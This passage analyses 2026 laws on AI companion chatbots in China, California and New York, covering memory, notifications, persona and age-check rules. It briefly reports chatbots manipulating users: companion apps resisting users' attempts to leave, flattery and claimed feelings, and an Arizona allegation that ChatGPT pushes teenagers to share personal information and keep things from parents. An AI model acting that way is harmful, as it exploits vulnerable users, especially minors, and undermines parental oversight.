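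China also has a regulation specifically for AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and that they took effect on 15 July. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) says they apply to services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication in continuous emotional interaction. An assistant that helps with spreadsheets is probably outside that definition, but giving it a persona could bring it within scope.

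For minors, the measures forbid content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. These duties fall on the provider, and neither a child nor a parent can waive them by ticking a box. Providers that don't comply are liable, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

The draft that the regulators published for comment in December 2025 would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave a conversation. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion, and companies would have needed separate consent to train their models on users' conversations. Judging by TikTok's experience, the evidence is weakest for the reminder. The duty to let people leave is more promising, because De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps tried to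 keep users as they were leaving.

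## American laws that set chatbot defaults

In 2026 California and New York passed laws that restrict what chatbots may remember about minors. California's law turns memory and notifications off for children and lets only a parent turn them back on. New York's law bans certain features for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. As of early December 2026, neither law had taken effect.

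### Adam's Law in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027 and apply to "companion chatbots", which California defines as systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs. Replika fits this definition, and ChatGPT probably does too, since people can use it as a friend even if most use it for other things.

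If a company lets under-18s use such a chatbot, the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires it to start them with these settings:

- memory of past conversations off
- push notifications off
- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots.

Only a parent can change these settings. If no parent has linked an account to the child's, the settings stay fixed. Parents of children under 16 must also be able to block access altogether.

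The memory rule's exceptions let a chatbot use old information to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply her preferences. It could therefore connect a loss of appetite in March with a request for a diet plan in May, as OpenAI wanted.

The notification rule has no exceptions, so a child who asks for a homework reminder every Monday can't get it as a push notification. The final rule is easier for parents to understand and harder to work around than a June 2026 draft, which would have barred notifications only at certain hours. But SB 1119 doesn't define "push notification", so it is unclear whether the term covers text messages like those OpenAI's dots send to adults. The law also sets no minimum break between sessions, so a child could stop after an hour, wait a minute and start her second hour.

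Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, praising the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Parents can't waive these rules on personas. The chatbot also must not discourage breaks, which would rule out most of the replies to a goodbye that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

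Legislators also weakened the bill by dropping a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors and a provision letting families seek punitive damages, both of which were in earlier versions tracked by CalMatters. Under the final law, families can still sue over actual harm, and public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

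### Memory at 16 and 17

The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. A chatbot can store their conversations for them to continue later, provided the company doesn't use the stored chats to build a lasting profile. Memory itself can apparently be on by default if the company has controls that stop it from weakening the chatbot's safety measures. For example, the company could prevent memory from bringing back topics the company considers risky.

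The wording is awkward because one clause requires companies to disable memory for every child, while another forbids them to provide it by default to older teenagers "unless" they have such controls. The second clause would be pointless if memory always had to be off by default, so a court would probably treat it as an exception to the first.

The rule on continuing old chats covers only older teenagers, so a 15-year-old who reopens yesterday's homework chat may count as using memory under the law. A company could argue that she is continuing the same conversation.

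### How a company finds out who is a child

Under SB 1119 a company can either determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child.

It determines age from the age range that a phone's operating system or an app store sends when somebody downloads and opens the app. If that fails, it uses the age determination in California's law on social media feeds. Many adults would never see an age check inside the chatbot. But a child whose phone is registered with a parent's date of birth would probably count as an adult.

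A company that treats all its users as children may turn on memory, notifications and longer sessions only for those it actually knows are adults. The persona rules, read literally, have no such exception, so the company couldn't offer romance even to known adults. Romantic companion apps will therefore have to determine their users' ages.

### New York's list of unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that a company may provide only after it has used an acceptable method to determine that the user isn't a minor. The features are therefore off for adults until they pass an age check, and stay off for minors even if their parents consent.

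A chatbot may not use what a user told it about personal matters or her own health or well-being more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session. It also may not ask unprompted questions about her emotions, claim human feelings or a personal or professional relationship with her, offer personal opinions, or flatter her. Other items on the list cover dangers such as self-harm, secrecy and sexual material, and the attorney general can add further features that simulate companionship to the list.

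New York's memory rule is narrower than California's, since an assistant can still remember an unfinished school project, but it has no exception for safety. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, by LaCasse, describes the signing, where Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The law's text doesn't go that far, because it restricts how a chatbot uses information, not whether the company stores it.

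New York allows some notifications. For example, an assistant can tell a teenager that a pair of trainers is now cheaper, but it can't message her to ask whether she is still feeling sad.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation. It exempts customer service bots, chatbots for internal business use, and productivity, research or technical tools that can't answer questions on other subjects. ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject, so the law very likely covers it.

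The first draft, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and let injured users sue for punitive damages. Legislators dropped both provisions, leaving enforcement to the attorney general. But they extended the flattery rule to cover all flattery, not just flattery that a chatbot put ahead of the user's safety.

### When New York's law starts

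Reports conflict on when the New York law takes effect. The final text gives 1 January 2027, as do *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (LaCasse, Yanes, 2026) and ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). In *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), Bot Mutiny mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027, but couldn't reconcile that date with the text. The first draft would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, on 26 April 2027, so it doesn't explain the June date either.

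The date is 1 January 2027 unless the state changes it. New York can amend a law's wording after the governor signs it, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) notes that such changes can come even after the legislature adjourns. The June date might have come from an agreement to make such a change. A company that relied on the June date would risk penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

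### One essay and one diagnosis

Suppose both laws are in force and no parent has linked an account. A 15-year-old, a 17-year-old and an adult who declines an age check each tell an assistant that they have diabetes and are writing an essay on the Civil War. A week later, each opens a new chat and asks for help with the essay and an idea for a snack. The table shows whether the assistant can use what each user told it earlier.

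| User | Essay, California | Diabetes, California | Essay, New York | Diabetes, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-year-old | No | Probably, as safety information | Probably | No |
| 17-year-old | Only if the company has the required controls, though she can reopen the old chat | Probably | Probably | No |
| Adult who declines | Yes, if her phone has already identified her as an adult; otherwise probably not | Yes, or probably | Probably | No |

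California's law makes the assistant forget the 15-year-old's homework but probably lets it remember the diabetes, assuming that suggesting a suitable snack counts as keeping the child safe. Under New York's law, the assistant can remember the homework but has to forget the diabetes. All three users have to mention the diabetes again in New York.

The two states also treat adults differently. In New York, a company can't accept an adult's word that she is over 18, so she has to go through some kind of age check or do without the listed features. In California, her phone may already have been used to establish that she is over 18 before she opened the app.

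Teenagers in California get no notifications and have to stop chatting after two hours, while those in New York have no time limit. California parents can turn on memory so that the assistant remembers, for example, a teenager's diabetes, but New York parents can't.

### SB 243 and the other states

California had already set a smaller default in SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. At least every three hours, companies had to remind users they knew were minors that the chatbot wasn't human and that they should take a break. Companies also had to take measures against sexually explicit material.

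SB 1119 deletes these duties six months before the new defaults begin, which seems to be a drafting error. The deletion has no delayed start, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. During those six months, California would require less for minors than it did in 2026. Companies would still need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and still have to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if people might be misled. Judging by TikTok's time limit, losing the reminder may not matter much.

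New York has had a companion law since November 2025, and S9051B leaves it in place. The law requires safety protocols and only the attorney general can enforce it, whereas SB 243 also allows private lawsuits, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains.

LaCasse reports that 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, most recently Hawaii. The laws vary a good deal, and Colorado's, for example, bans unpredictable rewards for children. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told ABC News that states are moving beyond disclosures and crisis protocols to chatbot design, and that other states could copy California or New York next year.

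States can also use older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws. *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Arizona alleges ChatGPT pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI said it had already built in protections for children. A settlement could impose default settings that apply only to ChatGPT.

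### The federal government

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how they test for harm, make money from engagement and approve characters. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry sets no defaults. It could still be valuable, because the FTC can demand figures that outside researchers can't get, such as how many teenagers turn a feature on.

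A federal law could override, or pre-empt, the state ones. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave child safety laws in place. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and in late October 2026 ABC News described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Pre-emption therefore looks like a smaller threat to these two laws than to state AI rules in general.

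### What a lock fixes

The overdraft rule left many of the people who needed it unprotected because banks could persuade them to opt in. Under SB 1119, a company gains much less by persuading a 15-year-old, because she can't change the setting. The restriction also applies to a lonely teenager who wants the feature without being persuaded.

California's locked default settings are most likely to stay in place for children whose parents take no action. If Mrkva's results apply here, these will often be the parents who know least about chatbots.

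Research supports some of the restrictions better than others. In trials with adults, memory alone did little to make people attached to a chatbot, while a warm manner did more. New York's rules against claiming feelings or a relationship and California's persona rules directly restrict that manner. The case for locking memory rests more on privacy and on signs that memory makes some models more agreeable. The attachment trials didn't include children, who may react differently.

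California's time limits are stricter than TikTok's, which teenagers could extend with a passcode. But the two-hour limit counts only time on one company's chatbots, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's app.

### What the lock leaves to parents

A parent who links an account to receive safety alerts can also turn on memory and notifications, and both her child and the company have a reason to ask her to. SB 1119 requires companies to promote parental controls through reminders, updates and tutorials, so they will regularly write to the parents who can turn these features on.

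The law forbids dark patterns in these controls, but a company may not need them to get parents to remove a protection. An accurate message such as "Memory is off, so Maya has to explain her project every time" could persuade many parents to turn memory on. California could require such messages to explain why the protection exists as prominently as they describe the benefit of removing it.

SB 1119 also doesn't specify how a company should check that the linked account belongs to a parent, so a child might be able to link an older brother's account or a second account of their own.

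Some less noticed provisions could matter as much as the defaults. By 2028 companies must test whether children and parents can find and use the controls, and they must repeat the test every two years. Independent audits must begin by 2029. Such checks seem necessary because Fairplay found many of Instagram's safety tools missing or easy to get around. But companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit before 2032, which probably exempts most companion apps until then.

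### What adults get

Both laws do little to protect adults. Once a company knows that a user is over 18, it can turn on memory, send unprompted messages and start her with an affectionate persona by default, even if she is isolated and talks to a companion every night. The older rules on suicidal users still protect her.

New York's S9051B also bundles these features together for adults. A woman who wants her assistant to remember her asthma has to pass an age check, which also allows the company to give her flattery and a companion that claims to love her. The company could ask about each feature separately, but S9051B doesn't require it to. A better law would let companies offer these features after the age check but require users to opt in to each one separately.

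### Objections to the scope

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Hochul to veto the New York bill. It argued that a 16-year-old doing research needs different rules from a 7-year-old playing games, and wanted the law to cover only children under 13, like the federal children's privacy law. That limit would have excluded Adam Raine, who was 16. The point about different ages is fair, but California's looser memory rule for older teenagers addresses it better than ending protection at 13 would.

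CCIA also said the bill conflicted with New York's 2025 companion law. The two seem compatible, since a company can both follow a safety protocol and leave out the banned features.

The Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version defined its terms too broadly and would effectively ban minors from useful tools. Legislators later dropped the rule on pronouns, and companies can comply by giving minors a plainer assistant. Whether they do that or exclude minors depends on how they interpret the remaining rules. Gluck asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If "good question" might count as flattery, a cautious company could decide to exclude teenagers. Clear examples of permitted replies would help, and the attorney general could include them in regulations.

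The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, urged Hochul to sign the bill unchanged and saw it as a strength that the industry hadn't written it. More than 300 mental health practitioners in New York also endorsed the bill.

The most serious problem with New York's law is that it has no safety exception for memory. Yanes cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A New York teenager can still use a chatbot this way, and the chatbot must not encourage self-harm. But if she mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks about painkillers on Tuesday, the law appears to forbid the chatbot from using Monday's conversation to interpret Tuesday's question. California's exception would fix this, though companies would have to prove that they use the stored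 information only for safety.

### Age checks and privacy

New York's protections for minors also require information from adults. Someone who used a chatbot anonymously may now have to scan her face or show a document to keep the features she had. But companies must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

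California's phone-based age signal spares most adults a stricter check like New York's, but it will miss more children if families share devices or enter the wrong age. Reducing those errors would require collecting more data. New York's check would be easier to justify if it applied only to relationship features and not to ordinary memory for adults.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, and two rulings on California's social media law suggest that laws setting chatbot defaults could be challenged too. In December 2024 a federal judge temporarily blocked limits on notifications to minors at night and during school hours, partly because other websites could still send similar ones. In September 2025 an appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a default that hid the number of likes on posts, even though parents could change it.

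A state could argue that chatbot output isn't speech in the constitutional sense. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. States can also cite a 2025 Supreme Court decision that allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites. But that decision concerned material that minors have no right to see, and most of what a chatbot tells a teenager is lawful.

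California's memory and time settings are probably easier to defend in court than New York's list, because they apply whatever the chatbot talks about, while New York's rules on opinions and flattery depend on what it says. A chatbot that tells a student "I think your second draft is stronger" may break New York's law, while one that says "The second draft is stronger" may not, and a judge could reasonably ask how that difference protects the student. Under both laws, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so New York could lose its ban on opinions and keep its limits on memory.
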